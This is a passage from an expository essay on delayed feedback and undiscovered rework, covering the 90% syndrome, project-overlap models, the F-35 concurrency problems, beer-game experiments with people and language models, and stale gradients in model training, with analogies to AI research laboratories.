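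Progress reports count undiscovered rework as finished because nobody can yet tell it apart from work done correctly. In a companion article, Cooper notes that a project reported as 90% complete may be only 70% complete. In that case, 20 of every 90 "finished" tasks contain an error. Progress then seems to stall while staff redo tasks that the reports have already counted, a pattern managers call the 90% syndrome.

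*Overcoming the 90% Syndrome* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) describes a chip project, code-named Python, at a large American semiconductor firm. The plan allowed 39 weeks and assumed that no work would return to an earlier stage. The project stayed close to schedule for 20 weeks and was 73% complete at the deadline. Progress then slowed from 1.8% to 0.9% a week, and the team finished in week 69. A second chip project, Rattlesnake, seemed to be 79% complete at its 34-week deadline, but tests of the first prototype revealed major problems, tests of the second revealed more, and the project took 81 weeks.

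Hidden errors were only one cause. Python's managers had also overestimated how fast people would work, and the unplanned repairs left the project short of staff. Abdel-Hamid (1988), in *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management*, traced the same pattern in a NASA software project to the combination of a low original estimate and inaccurate measurement of progress, which was hard to see. Ford and Sterman found that staff may also hide known rework from managers and colleagues. A complete log of a research agent's work could expose such concealment, but it could not list errors that nobody has found.

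### An illustration with 100 tasks

The simulation below is an illustration, and its numbers do not describe any real laboratory. The starting values come from a student exercise in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Product Development Recitation* (2013). A project has 100 tasks and four programmers, who each complete one task a month. They get 25% of tasks wrong, and it takes about four months to discover an error. For simplicity, a task found to be wrong immediately rejoins the remaining work, and redoing it takes as long as doing it the first time.

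Let *U* be the number of tasks in undiscovered rework, *e* the error rate, *r* the number of tasks completed per month and *τ* the average time to discover an error. Then

d*U*/d*t* = *e* · *r* − *U*/*τ*

The first term is the flow of new errors into the stock, and the second is the flow out as people find them. If the project never ran out of work, the two flows would eventually balance at

*U* = *e* · *r* · *τ*

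which is Little's law applied to the faulty tasks alone. The table keeps the error rate at 25% and changes the other two quantities. It treats the project as really complete when 99 of the 100 tasks are correct.

| Tasks per month | Months to discover an error | Reports reach 100% | Hidden errors at that point | Really complete | Hidden errors if work never ran out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | month 32 | 4 | month 39 | 4 |
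| 40 | 4 | month 2.7 | 20 | month 18.5 | 40 |
| 4 | 12 | month 30 | 11 | month 68 | 12 |
| 40 | 12 | month 2.6 | 23 | month 53 | 120 |

Four programmers would finish in 25 months if they made no errors. With errors, the project is reported as 100% complete in month 32 but isn't finished until month 39.

When the team works ten times as fast, reported progress reaches 100% in about a twelfth of the time, but the project still takes about half the time to actually finish. Nearly all the remaining time is spent waiting for errors to be discovered. If errors take a year to discover, the same speed-up only moves actual completion from month 68 to month 53. Reported progress also reaches 100% slightly earlier when errors take longer to discover, because fewer of them are found in time to interrupt the work.

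The last column is probably closest to an AI laboratory, which doesn't run out of design decisions to make. To get from 40 hidden errors back to 4 without finding errors sooner, the laboratory would have to cut its error rate to 2.5%.

If the tasks are unrelated, doing ten times as much work may well justify making ten times as many errors. That may not hold when later tasks build on earlier ones.

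### How hidden errors multiply

Cooper argues that dependent work takes in the hidden errors and then needs rework of its own, and that tight schedules and parallel tasks make this worse. Lin, Abdel-Hamid and Sherif (1992), in *Software-Engineering Process Simulation Model (SEPS)*, put the idea into an equation for software development at NASA. With two symbols renamed, it is

new errors per unit of time = *P* · *N* · *Y* · *M* + *P* · *H* · *Z*

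*P* is the rate at which the team produces work, and *N* is the normal number of errors per unit of work. *Y* raises that number when the schedule is tight, and *M* raises it when the team includes more inexperienced people. In the second half of the equation, *H* is the density of undiscovered errors inherited from the previous phase, and *Z*, the explosion factor, is the number of new errors that each of them causes. Between requirements analysis and coding, Lin and colleagues put *Z* at about 15 for ground software and about 25 for flight software.

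They checked the model against a NASA project to write ground software for the Cosmic Background Explorer satellite. The project grew from an estimated 94,100 lines of code to 163,200, and from 85 weeks to 110. The model's dates for the phases were typically off by only two weeks, but the modellers had supplied an estimate of how much the project would grow and had set about twenty other parameters to fit the project. They also compared staffing, effort and dates, not the number of hidden errors, so the match is only weak evidence that the explosion factor is right.

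Another simulation, in *Project Dynamics* (Lyneis, 2012), suggests how much work these side effects might add. It models a project of 1,000 tasks in which people normally get 85% right and each complete one task a month. The simulated project takes 1,570 person-months, well over its budget of 1,200. Counting only the original tasks and the work of redoing failures, including failed repairs, gives 1,000/0.85, or about 1,176 person-months. That calculation leaves out inherited errors, mistakes made in haste and the inexperience of staff who join late, all of which the model includes. Inherited errors would carry over to AI research because they depend on the work rather than on who does it. Some of the other effects might not, because research agents don't get tired and a new copy of an agent needs less time to settle in than a new employee.

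In a project with a fixed series of phases, an error can pass down only a few times. In a stream of work without an end, it can go on multiplying. To see this in the illustration, suppose each hidden error spoils a share *s* of all new tasks for as long as it stays hidden, and people have to find each of the resulting errors separately. The stock then settles at

*U* = *e* · *r* · *τ* / (1 − *s* · *r* · *τ*)

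as long as *s* · *r* · *τ* is below 1. This product is the number of further errors that one hidden error causes before somebody finds it. Let *s* be 1.25% and the discovery time four months. At four tasks a month, each hidden error causes 0.2 others, and the stock rises only from 4 to 5. At 40 tasks a month, each causes two others, and the stock never settles. It eventually doubles about every 2.8 months until most new work is faulty. To stop this, the laboratory would have to bring the average discovery time below two months.

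So a tenfold rise in speed can turn a small nuisance into runaway growth, even if nobody becomes more careless. But this result depends heavily on *s* staying the same. A constant *s* is plausible when every task changes one compact thing, such as a training recipe whose parts all affect each other. In a codebase that grows with every task, new work is spread over more and more old work, so any one error spoils a smaller share of the new work and the growth may never start. Repairing the original error may also reveal everything that depended on it. Nobody can tell which case applies to a given laboratory without measuring *s*.

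### When it pays to overlap

Starting a later stage before an earlier one has finished is called overlap, or concurrency in the weapons industry. Ford and Sterman used their model of the Python project to test how much overlap is useful. In the base case, 5% of the project reached the customer with errors. When they let the stages overlap 50% more, the project took 22% less time, but the share with errors rose to 6.7%. A further increase of the same size saved only another 6% of the time.

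Total work in the simulation also fell, from 1.55 times the original scope to 1.27 times, even though overlap meant redoing more work whenever an error turned up. Errors got further through the project before anyone noticed them, so the project went through fewer rounds of repair before it ended. Some of the saving came from not fixing errors that the team would have fixed without overlap.

The rise in errors comes partly from an assumption. Ford and Sterman set the chance of catching an error to fall as overlap increases, because engineers in their field studies had described cutting checks short under time pressure. Some had put early parts into later prototypes because there was no time to wait for better ones. The assumption is reasonable for people under that pressure, but a laboratory that automated its checks might keep them equally thorough at any speed.

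Whether 22% less time is worth a third more errors depends on the project and on how much harm an escaped error does. *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities* (Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney, 1997) distinguishes projects by two properties, evolution and sensitivity. It considers two stages, where the later one needs information from the earlier one. Evolution is how quickly that information approaches its final value, and sensitivity is how much time the later stage needs to absorb a change in it.

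Suppose a design stage takes 10 weeks and needs a figure that an earlier stage will settle after 12 weeks. Doing one after the other takes 22 weeks. If the designers start after four weeks with a preliminary figure, they finish after 14 weeks plus any time spent on revisions, so overlapping the stages saves time if revisions take less than eight weeks. If the figure then changes by two units and each unit takes a week of redesign, the project finishes after 16 weeks. If each unit takes five weeks, it finishes after 24, two weeks later than if the designers had waited. But if the figure had nearly settled by week 4 and changed by only half a unit, the project would take 16.5 weeks even at five weeks of redesign per unit.

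Overlap therefore works best when information settles early and later work can easily absorb changes. If information settles early but changes are hard to absorb, the earlier team can finalize its figure ahead of time and accept that it will be slightly worse. If information settles late but changes are easy to absorb, the later team can start with a rough figure and revise. The worst case is when information settles late and changes are hard to absorb. The teams can then try to split the information into parts and pass on those that settle early, but otherwise it is better to wait.

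The research agent that added code to its training data faced the worst case, because feedback on that decision came late and ten later changes depended on it. An isolated bug fix that a test can check in minutes is at the other extreme. A laboratory could therefore overlap building and testing heavily in some of its work and still have good reason to wait for results in other work.

People on the same project don't always agree on how much their work depends on earlier work being finished. Ford and Sterman asked four members of the Python project how much of the design could go ahead with only part of the specification. The marketing representative and the product architect, who supplied the specification, thought the designers could start early, but the designer and the design manager thought the designers needed most of the specification first. This disagreement had caused conflict and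 delay in earlier projects.

Early test results are especially hard to design around. Tahera, Earl and Eckert (2017), in *A Method for Improving Overlapping of Testing and Design*, point out that testing reveals unexpected flaws, whereas design gradually refines a value. They interviewed eight engineers at a British diesel engine maker, where most changes came near the end of long tests and led to a lot of redesign. The 1997 model implies that the company should have waited for the results, but it often overlapped testing and design because test engines arrived late and it needed a design in hand to order parts for the next stage. Tahera and colleagues suggest running computer simulations alongside the physical tests as a fast proxy, so that designers get a better estimate before the final result.

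A team that postpones all later work until it trusts the design may also delay finding the design's errors, a drawback that the two-stage example leaves out. Cooper observes that later work and testing expose most errors. In one of Lyneis's example models, the designers can find at most 60% of their own errors, and others find the rest only when they build and test the design. Building a few prototypes early exposes the errors without committing the team to hundreds of copies.

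*Measuring the Effectiveness of Overlapping Development Activities* (*Management Science*, 1999) provides some statistical support for the 1997 model. It examined 140 completed projects in several electronics industries and found that overlap saved more time when projects could resolve their uncertainty early. However, it measured success by completion time, and a project can finish early with many errors still undetected.

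### The F-35 fighter

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the US military and allied countries. The Pentagon began buying production aircraft in 2007, with most of the flight testing still ahead, because older fighters were wearing out and it expected computer simulation to catch most design flaws before flight. Frank Kendall, who later ran the Pentagon's weapons buying, called the decision "acquisition malpractice".

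*$21 Billion Worth of F-35 Concurrency Orphans*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, puts US spending on the F-35s bought between 2007 and 2014 at $39.4 billion. Under the plans at the time, the armed services would have nearly 800 aircraft in hand or in production before testing had fully proved the design. The "orphans" are early aircraft that the services might never bring up to the final standard.

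Each aircraft built before a flaw is found needs its own repair, or retrofit. In 2013 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported an estimate of about $1.7 billion for retrofitting the aircraft in the first ten production batches. That is less than 5% of what POGO says the Pentagon paid for the aircraft of 2007 to 2014 alone.

F-35 purchases continued while testing fell behind. By 2022 the programme was acquiring up to 152 aircraft a year, according to the GAO report quoted by Defense One (2022), but it still lacked a simulator needed for the last operational tests, which check whether military crews can use a weapon effectively in realistic conditions. Reason reported the GAO's warning that at this pace the Pentagon would have bought a third of all its F-35s before it knew the results, and that every additional aircraft raised the possible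 retrofit bill. The programme has since completed its initial operational testing. By then its total acquisition costs were $46.6 billion above the 2012 baseline, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024). Even if retrofits had cost three times the 2013 estimate, they would account for only about a ninth of that increase.

The same problem recurred with Block 4, an upgrade that adds weapons, better radar and electronic warfare systems. Block 4 depends on new computers and software known as Technology Refresh 3. Lockheed Martin began installing the computers before the software was ready, and in April 2024 newly built aircraft were going straight into storage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, which attributed the delay to concurrency. All 110 aircraft that the company delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days, according to AVweb's *F-35 Continues to Face Major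 Delays*. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) reported that by September 2025, Block 4 was more than $6 billion over its original estimate and at least five years behind schedule.

Between fiscal years 2021 and 2025, the share of time that F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67% to 44%, and the share of time they could fly all of them fell from 38% to 25%, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reported that Air Force officials blamed part of the 2025 drop on new aircraft that could not do their job because their software was late. The officials also blamed scarce parts and corrosion, so concurrency explains only some of the decline.

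Only some of these troubles are examples of undiscovered rework, which here consists of flaws in aircraft already built that tests have not yet revealed. When the Pentagon accepts an aircraft without finished software, it knows that the work is incomplete. But the programme has trouble keeping count even of the problems it knows about. The GAO wants it to track the combined risks and costs of major variances, which are significant departures from the agreed specification that the Pentagon accepts. The GAO reports that in February 2026 officials said they would not set up such a system until they better understood its benefits.

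The comparison with AI is limited because an F-35 is a physical object. A flaw in 800 aircraft needs 800 repairs, whereas a company that finds a flaw in an AI model can replace the model for all its users at once. But in AI research, as in the F-35 program, later work depends on earlier work. The aircraft's designers, for instance, planned Block 4 around computers that didn't yet work properly.

### Weapons programmes as a group

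The F-35 is famous because it went wrong, so it can't show how often overlap between development and production causes trouble. For that we need programmes chosen without regard to how they turned out. *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (Congressional Budget Office, 1988) compared a group of major programmes and found no strong relationship between overlap and cost growth. *Cost Implications of Design/Build Concurrency* (Birchler, Christle and Groo, 2011) measured overlap as the share of development money authorised in the same years as production money, and found that overlap alone did not predict cost growth.

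This is a serious problem for anyone who cites the F-35 as evidence that building before testing is finished generally raises costs. If overlap were the main cause of overruns, programmes with more overlap should tend to overrun more. The F-35 had many other difficulties, including three versions with conflicting requirements and an enormous amount of new software, and it might have gone far over budget even on a slower schedule.

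But the 1997 model would also predict a weak overall relationship. If overlap saves money in programmes whose designs settle early and wastes it in the others, the two effects can cancel out in the average. To tell these effects apart, the studies would need to record how late the surprises came in each programme and how much they cost to absorb. The electronics study partly did this by grouping projects by how early they resolved their uncertainty, and it found a difference.

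The choice of which programmes to overlap could also hide an effect. Managers who trust a design are more willing to start production early, so the most concurrent programmes may have been the safest to begin with. Cost growth is also measured against the original estimate, so retrofits that planners budgeted for don't count as growth, even though they cost just as much.

The measure of overlap is also rough. A programme that receives money for development and production in the same year may be building an untested design, or it may be making a minor upgrade to a proven one. The rework cycle predicts trouble only in the first case. Small samples make real correlations easy to miss. With 30 programmes, a correlation must reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.36, the study would miss it about half the time.

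Overlapping testing and production is probably dangerous when test results come late, changes are expensive and the production line keeps running, and fairly harmless otherwise. The F-35 met those conditions unusually well.

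## Experiments on people and language models facing delayed effects

It is hard to tell how much of a weapons programme's trouble comes from late feedback, because there are so many other possible causes. In a laboratory game, researchers can set the delay and hold everything else fixed. In the best known of these games, players order beer, and they usually do far worse than a simple rule would. Much of the shortfall comes from players correcting a problem again before their earlier corrections have had time to work.

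### The beer distribution game

MIT has used the beer distribution game to teach management students since about 1960. Four players run a supply chain as its retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, every player ships beer to the customer below them and decides how much to order from the supplier above, while the factory decides how much to brew. An order takes at least four weeks to arrive, or three for the factory, and longer if the supplier has run out. Each week, a player pays 50 cents for every case in stock and $1 for every case owed to a customer. The four try to keep their total costs low, but they may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what the public buys.

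The game starts in balance, with 12 cases in every stock and customers buying 4 cases a week. The only change is that customers buy 8 cases a week from week 5 on. Even a retailer who immediately orders 8 receives only 4 a week for the next four weeks. Customers want 16 more cases than arrive in that time, so the retailer uses up the stock of 12, owes customers 4 cases, and has to order extra for a while to catch up. The wholesaler sees a large order, can't tell that part of it is temporary, and faces the same problem with bigger numbers.

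Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, collected 48 games and kept the 11 with reliable records, which had 44 players, a mix of MIT students and business executives. The most erratic games tended to have the most bookkeeping errors, so the remaining sample probably makes the players look slightly better than they were. Even so, the average team's costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule that used the same information and the best settings Sterman could find.

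On average, a player's backlog reached 35 cases, and the stock then rebounded to 40. Factory orders peaked at 32 cases a week, so a rise of 4 in customer orders became a rise of 28 at the factory. Researchers call this growth the bullwhip effect. A full swing took about 21 weeks, roughly five times the minimum delay. The equation for a single loop gives a length of four to five delays for swings that neither grow nor die out quickly. The match is only rough because the delay lengthens whenever a supplier runs out of stock.

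### Orders already on the way

To find out what the players were doing, Sterman fitted an ordering rule to each of them. Slightly simplified, it is

order = expected demand + *a* · (target − stock − *w* · orders on the way)

with no order allowed to be negative. Here *a* is the fraction of a shortage that the player tries to make up each week, and *w* is the share of orders on the way that the player takes into account. At *w* = 1 the player counts all of them, and at *w* = 0 the player forgets each order until it arrives. The best settings were *a* = 1 and *w* = 1. On average, the fitted rule explained 71% of the variation in players' orders, and the average *w* was only 0.34. Just five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds of what they had on order.

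Sterman compares a player who ignores orders already placed to a hungry diner who orders another dinner each time the waiter passes, and stops only when the first one arrives. One factory player ignored everything on order (*w* = 0) and tried to make up about two-thirds of any shortage each week (*a* = 0.65). When the distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20, this player tried to make up the same shortage three weeks in a row, and the factory's orders reached 50. The factory's stock later peaked at 69 cases, while the distributor was ordering only about 5 a week. Another factory player, who counted everything on order, produced smaller swings than the distributor, whose orders peaked at 50.

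Counting every order on the way is the same as keeping a Smith predictor's full list of corrections that have not yet taken effect. In the earlier example, with an error of 10, a correction of 0.3 and a delay of ten decisions, keeping this list eliminated the growing swings in the error. If the decision-maker counts only 34% of the pending corrections, as the average beer game player does with pending orders, the error swings to −10.7 and then to +9.6, so the swings shrink very slowly. If the delay doubles to twenty decisions, the swings grow.

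In general, if corrections work as expected, their size *c* follows

*c*(*n*+1) = (1 − *aw*) · *c*(*n*) − *a*(1 − *w*) · *c*(*n*−*d*)

For any *a* between 0 and 1, the swings die out at every delay if *w* is at least one half. If *w* is lower, a long enough delay makes them grow. Decision-makers can therefore stay stable without fully accounting for the orders they have already placed, but the average player would account for too little of them as more decisions fit into the delay. Faster AI research could make this habit harmful where it was once harmless, because developers would make more decisions before seeing the results of earlier ones. Developers who adjust the training data two or three times before the first adjustment reaches a released model are neglecting their earlier adjustments, as players neglect their earlier orders.

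### Neglect and missing information

Most players in the beer game also never see what the public buys, which could cause swings even if they remembered every order. However, each player had a written record of their own orders in front of them, including the ones they forgot. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, ran a version in which everyone knew how customer demand varied, and the bullwhip effect persisted.

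People make the same mistake when they play alone. In *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989), each player made the investment decisions for a simulated economy, with complete information and no time limit. The players still produced large cycles and failed to account for investments they had already ordered.

Few of the beer game players recognized their own part in the swings. When Sterman asked them afterwards to draw what customers had bought, most drew a rise to between 12 and 40 cases a week and then a collapse. Many thought better forecasts of demand would have helped, but even a perfect forecast doesn't stop someone who ignores the orders they have already placed from ordering too much. A laboratory whose models alternate between refusing too much and too little might similarly blame changes in its users' behavior.

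Sterman doubts that managers of real companies forget what they have on order. More often, the pending orders are spread among competitors who cannot see each other's plans, as when many developers start building offices at the same time. These competitors lack information, and so do research agents that correct the same fault without knowing about each other. A shared log could solve this problem, but it would not help an agent that can read the log and still ignores the pending changes.

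### Delay, feedback strength and practice

*A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (Diehl, 1989) varied delay and feedback strength separately. Each person managed a stock on a computer, and their actions also changed the disturbance they were trying to correct. People did worse when this side effect was stronger, in either direction. Diehl could not show that the length of its delay mattered, but only the side effect was delayed, so the result is little evidence about delays in the main correction. Later work, including *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995) and experiments by the psychologist Berndt Brehmer, found that longer delays worsened performance. In Don Kleinmuntz's studies of changing environments, people sometimes did worse than simple rules.

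Knowing what makes a task hard doesn't seem to be enough to handle it. In *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002), participants recorded the reasons for their decisions. They were aware of the features that made the task hard but could not cope with them with either feedback format.

The evidence on practice is more encouraging. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets* (Paich and Sterman, 1993), people managed a new product over repeated trials. Their average scores rose, but complex feedback still hurt their performance. In two experiments by Fu and Gonzalez, people improved significantly at the beer game with repeated play. People can probably learn to handle a particular delay if they experience it from start to finish many times. A session of the beer game takes 90 minutes, but a laboratory that waits 12 weeks for each answer gets only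 about four a year.

Nobody has shown that financial rewards would improve people's performance. Sterman's players each bet $1 for a chance to win about $4, which seemed to motivate them strongly. He didn't vary the stakes, but he cites other decision experiments in which larger rewards made no significant difference to performance or even worsened it.

### Language models in the same game

A language model can reread its whole record before every decision, so we might expect it to count its pending orders. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this with two pairs of models, DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 with GPT-5. The first model in each pair is a standard model, and the second is built for longer reasoning. Customers bought a random number of cases between 0 and 8 each week. Every team played 32 games of 20 weeks, both with and without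 information about the other players' stocks and backlogs.

The table gives the median variance of orders, a measure of how much they fluctuate. Customer demand in this version has a variance of 6.7. The human figures come from an earlier replication of Croson and Donohue's experiment at two American universities.

| Players | Own information only | Shared information |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 |
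| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 11.9 |
| People, first university | 20.5 | 17.6 |
| People, second university | 30.9 | 19.8 |

The typical standard model was about as unsteady as the typical person, and the reasoning models were steadier. People and models differed far more in their averages than in their medians. Without shared information, average variance was between 29 and 58 for the models, but over 1,000 for people at one university and over 8,000 at the other, because a few players ordered enormous amounts. The models avoided the worst human failures, but Jiang and colleagues found that in every configuration, with or without shared information, the models made the usual mistake of giving too little weight to orders already on the way. A simple rule that subtracts incoming shipments did not underweight them and produced no significant bullwhip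 effect.

When the players could not see each other's stocks, giving only the wholesaler, distributor or factory a reasoning model instead of a standard one lowered that player's costs but raised the team's total costs. The team did best when all four players had reasoning models and shared information.

*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found the bullwhip effect in all five models it tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed the worst effect, although it had been the best of the five at a one-off ordering problem in which earlier orders don't matter. Skill at single decisions, which many AI tests measure, may therefore be a poor predictor of skill at a series of decisions with delayed effects.

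Newer models can manage a supply chain at much lower cost than people. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared models with more than 100 Georgia Tech students. Older models incurred roughly twice the costs of the student teams, but GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the students' and those of the small model Qwen-3 4B were 77% lower. The students may not be a demanding comparison. If their costs were as far above the best rule's as those of Sterman's players, Qwen's costs would still have been more than twice that rule's.

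The models were also unreliable. Over 30 identical games, GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927 and its worst was 8,644. Qwen's orders varied from game to game even when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, and the variation was larger closer to the factory. Because demand was constant in those games, all of the variation came from the models' own decisions.

### Prompts, shared information and training

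Long and colleagues took the most common of 10 and then 100 answers per decision, which should remove random mistakes, but the models' orders stayed about as unstable as before. They attribute this to errors the answers share, such as overreacting to a backlog or neglecting orders on the way. A laboratory that asks a hundred copies of the same research agent to vote on a correction may run into the same problem.

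Better prompts mostly helped weaker models. A more specific statement of the goal cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44% but made almost no difference to the more advanced models. In *Socratic Iterative Reasoning*, Boussioux, Chen and colleagues (2025) made GPT-4o's orders steadier and cheaper with a structured series of questions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped less.

Sharing information usually helps, but not always. When Long and colleagues told every player what customers were currently buying, costs fell by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. But telling players about stocks or orders on the way helped little and often made the swings worse. This is further evidence that the models have trouble using information rather than getting it.

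Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) are more pessimistic in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*. They repeated Croson and Donohue's experiment with 11 models, none of them reasoning models, and only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini became significantly steadier when players could see each other's stocks. Their results differ from Jiang and colleagues' partly because they required a *p*-value below 0.01. Only DeepSeek-V3 would have met that threshold in Jiang and colleagues' comparison of typical variances, but it failed Zhang and colleagues' own test, so the details of the setup must matter too.

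Training had the largest effect. Long and colleagues had Qwen play many simulated games and rewarded each order according to the costs that followed over the rest of the game. Average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and the worst cost in 30 games fell from 2,847 to 1,353. This worked when all four players shared one model. When each role had a separate model trained only on its own costs, the team did worse than with no training. Without any training, a simple spending limit cut the worst cost by 45% by blocking the panic orders that cause the largest swings.

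Another remedy is to let ordinary software handle the arithmetic. In *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026), a language model gathers the facts of an inventory problem and passes them to a program that calculates the orders. With one-day deliveries, this cost 26.8% less than letting the language model choose the orders, and with seven-day deliveries it cost 33.8% less. The paper attributes this modest growth in the advantage to orders in transit, which the program tracks explicitly. If the model orders daily, lengthening the delivery time from one day to seven has the same effect as making seven times as many decisions during a fixed delay.

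A program's count can also be wrong. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes a standard formula that recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 units as in transit. A Gemini model identified some of those orders as lost, reduced the figure to 390 and ordered 210 more. The formula's error was the same as that of a developer who keeps subtracting a correction that never worked. In another example, Gemini gave too much weight to a few weeks of sales and kept revising its estimate of demand. These are single cases, but they suggest that a good system would use software to keep the list and a language model to flag entries that look wrong.

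### How far the games resemble research

In some ways the games are harder than AI development. Developers can discuss their changes, withdraw one before the next training run and go back to an earlier model, while players in the beer game can't talk to each other, cancel an order or return to last month's stock. The language models tested also date from 2025 or earlier, and the newer ones generally did better.

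Research is harder than the beer game in other ways. A beer game player knows the target, which is enough stock and no more, and can see from a cost in dollars how far off they are. Developers often don't know the best refusal rate or the best share of code in the training data, so they have to look for the target while they correct towards it. The structure of the game is also stable. An order for ten cases brings ten cases, whereas a change that helps one model generation may do nothing for the next. Even *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a more elaborate test with drifting demand, two shipping routes and an expensive air service, gives the agent rough figures for how much customers buy and how long the slower route takes. Training on tasks like these could teach an agent to remember its pending changes, but not to predict what an untried change will do.

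Sterman's method could still show whether a laboratory makes the beer players' mistake of giving too little weight to corrections that have yet to take effect. The records that would reveal the laboratory's gain would also show which similar changes were still pending when it made each correction. If people or research agents make equally large corrections whether or not similar changes are pending, their *w* is close to zero.

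## Training experiments with out-of-date feedback

Machine learning also has a delay problem, and researchers can measure it much more precisely than delays in a company or a beer game. To train a large model quickly, engineers often use many machines at once. Each machine copies the model, calculates an update to improve it and sends the update back. By then, other machines have changed the model, so the update is out of date. An update's staleness is the number of times the model has been updated since the machine copied it. Researchers can set the staleness, repeat the same run without it and compare the two.

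### Updating a model with old gradients

Training lowers a model's loss, a number that measures how bad its outputs are. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each update moves the model's parameters a small step in the opposite direction. The learning rate *η* sets the size of the step.

Take a single parameter at a distance *x* from its best value, with a loss of ½*hx*². The curvature *h* describes how steeply the loss rises on either side of the minimum, and the gradient is *hx*. If every gradient is *d* updates old, then

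*x*(*n*+1) = *x*(*n*) − *ηh* · *x*(*n*−*d*)

This is the stepwise feedback loop from the mathematical theory, with *ηh* as the fraction of the reported error that each decision removes. Near a minimum, a model with many parameters behaves like many such loops side by side, one for each direction of curvature. The most sharply curved direction becomes unstable first, so it sets the limit for the whole model.

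*At Stability's Edge* (Giladi, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2019) shows that at long delays, the largest safe learning rate is inversely proportional to the delay. With a delay of 32 updates, *ηh* has to stay below 0.048, compared with 2 when there is no delay, so the largest safe learning rate is about 41 times smaller.

To test the rule, they trained an image classifier until it settled at a minimum, then added delay and looked for the highest learning rate at which it stayed there. That rate fell with delay, as the equation predicts. They also trained networks from scratch with a delay of 32. ResNet44, which sorts pictures into ten classes, scored 90.4% without delay and 10.0% with it, no better than guessing. Lowering the learning rate in line with the delay brought the score back to 88.6%, and 30% more training raised it to 91.7%. Another network, VGG11, recovered from 10.0% to only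 61.4% without the extra training, so the rule prevents instability, but training with delay can still take longer.

Momentum makes delayed feedback more harmful. Many training methods use momentum, which repeats part of the previous update in the next one and speeds up learning when feedback is prompt. When gradients are delayed, it adds changes whose effects the gradients don't yet reflect. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, turning momentum off cut the error rate of delayed training from 28.1% to 25.5%, compared with 23.8% for training without delay.

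If 33 machines take turns updating a model, each gradient is 32 updates old. Updates arrive 33 times as often as with one machine, but each has to be about 41 times smaller. As in the simple feedback loop, acting more often therefore doesn't remove the error any sooner. Arjevani, Shamir and Srebro (2018), in *A Tight Convergence Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delayed Updates*, prove a similar result: for quadratic losses and exact gradients, delayed gradient descent does no better than a method that waits for the result of each step before taking the next.

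Real gradients are noisy because each machine estimates its gradient from a small sample of the data. Averaging out the noise takes many small steps, which may be small enough to be safe despite the delay. In that case, extra machines help by supplying more samples to average.

Some evidence suggests that delay can help. *Towards Understanding the Generalizability of Delayed Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) reports that at a suitable learning rate, more delay reduced the generalization error, the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. But a model can also narrow that gap by learning its training data less well, so this result is consistent with the loss of accuracy in Giladi and colleagues' networks.

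### What delay costs a learner

In many problems, the learner has no gradient to show which way to move. It only chooses among options and later finds out how well it did. Online learning theory measures performance in such problems by regret, which is how much more reward the learner would have received by choosing the single best option every time. When feedback arrives without delay, a good learner's regret typically grows like √*n* after *n* decisions, so its average regret per decision shrinks towards zero.

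*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that delay multiplies regret in adversarial problems but only adds to it in random ones. In an adversarial problem, the results can change in any way, including the worst possible way for the learner. In a random problem, each option has fixed odds.

The adversarial result builds on work by Marcelo Weinberger and Erik Ordentlich from 2002. Suppose every result arrives *d* decisions late. Their solution is to run *d* + 1 separate learners that take turns. By the time a learner's turn comes round again, its last result has arrived, so no learner experiences any delay. But each one learns from only *n*/(*d* + 1) decisions. If a single learner without delay has a regret of √*n*, the total is

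(*d* + 1) · √(*n*/(*d* + 1)) = √((*d* + 1) · *n*)

Although the learners share nothing, no method has a better worst case when feedback eventually shows how every option would have done. An adversary can keep the best option the same for a block of *d* + 1 decisions and then change it. The learner has to make all the decisions in a block before seeing any result from it, so in effect it makes far fewer separate decisions, each with *d* + 1 times as much at stake. Joulani and colleagues could not prove the same limit for learners that see only the results of their own choices, because such a learner can gain extra information by trying several options within a block.

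When the odds are fixed, an old result is as informative as a new one. Joulani and colleagues store the results for each option in a queue and let an ordinary learner use them as if they had just arrived. If the learner selects an option whose queue is empty, the system keeps choosing that option until a result comes in. For each option, the number of extra choices is at most the largest number of its results that were pending at once. The loss from delay is therefore at most that number times the amount by which the option falls short of the best one, summed over all options. The pending results belong to decisions in flight, so the number of decisions in flight directly limits the loss in this setting.

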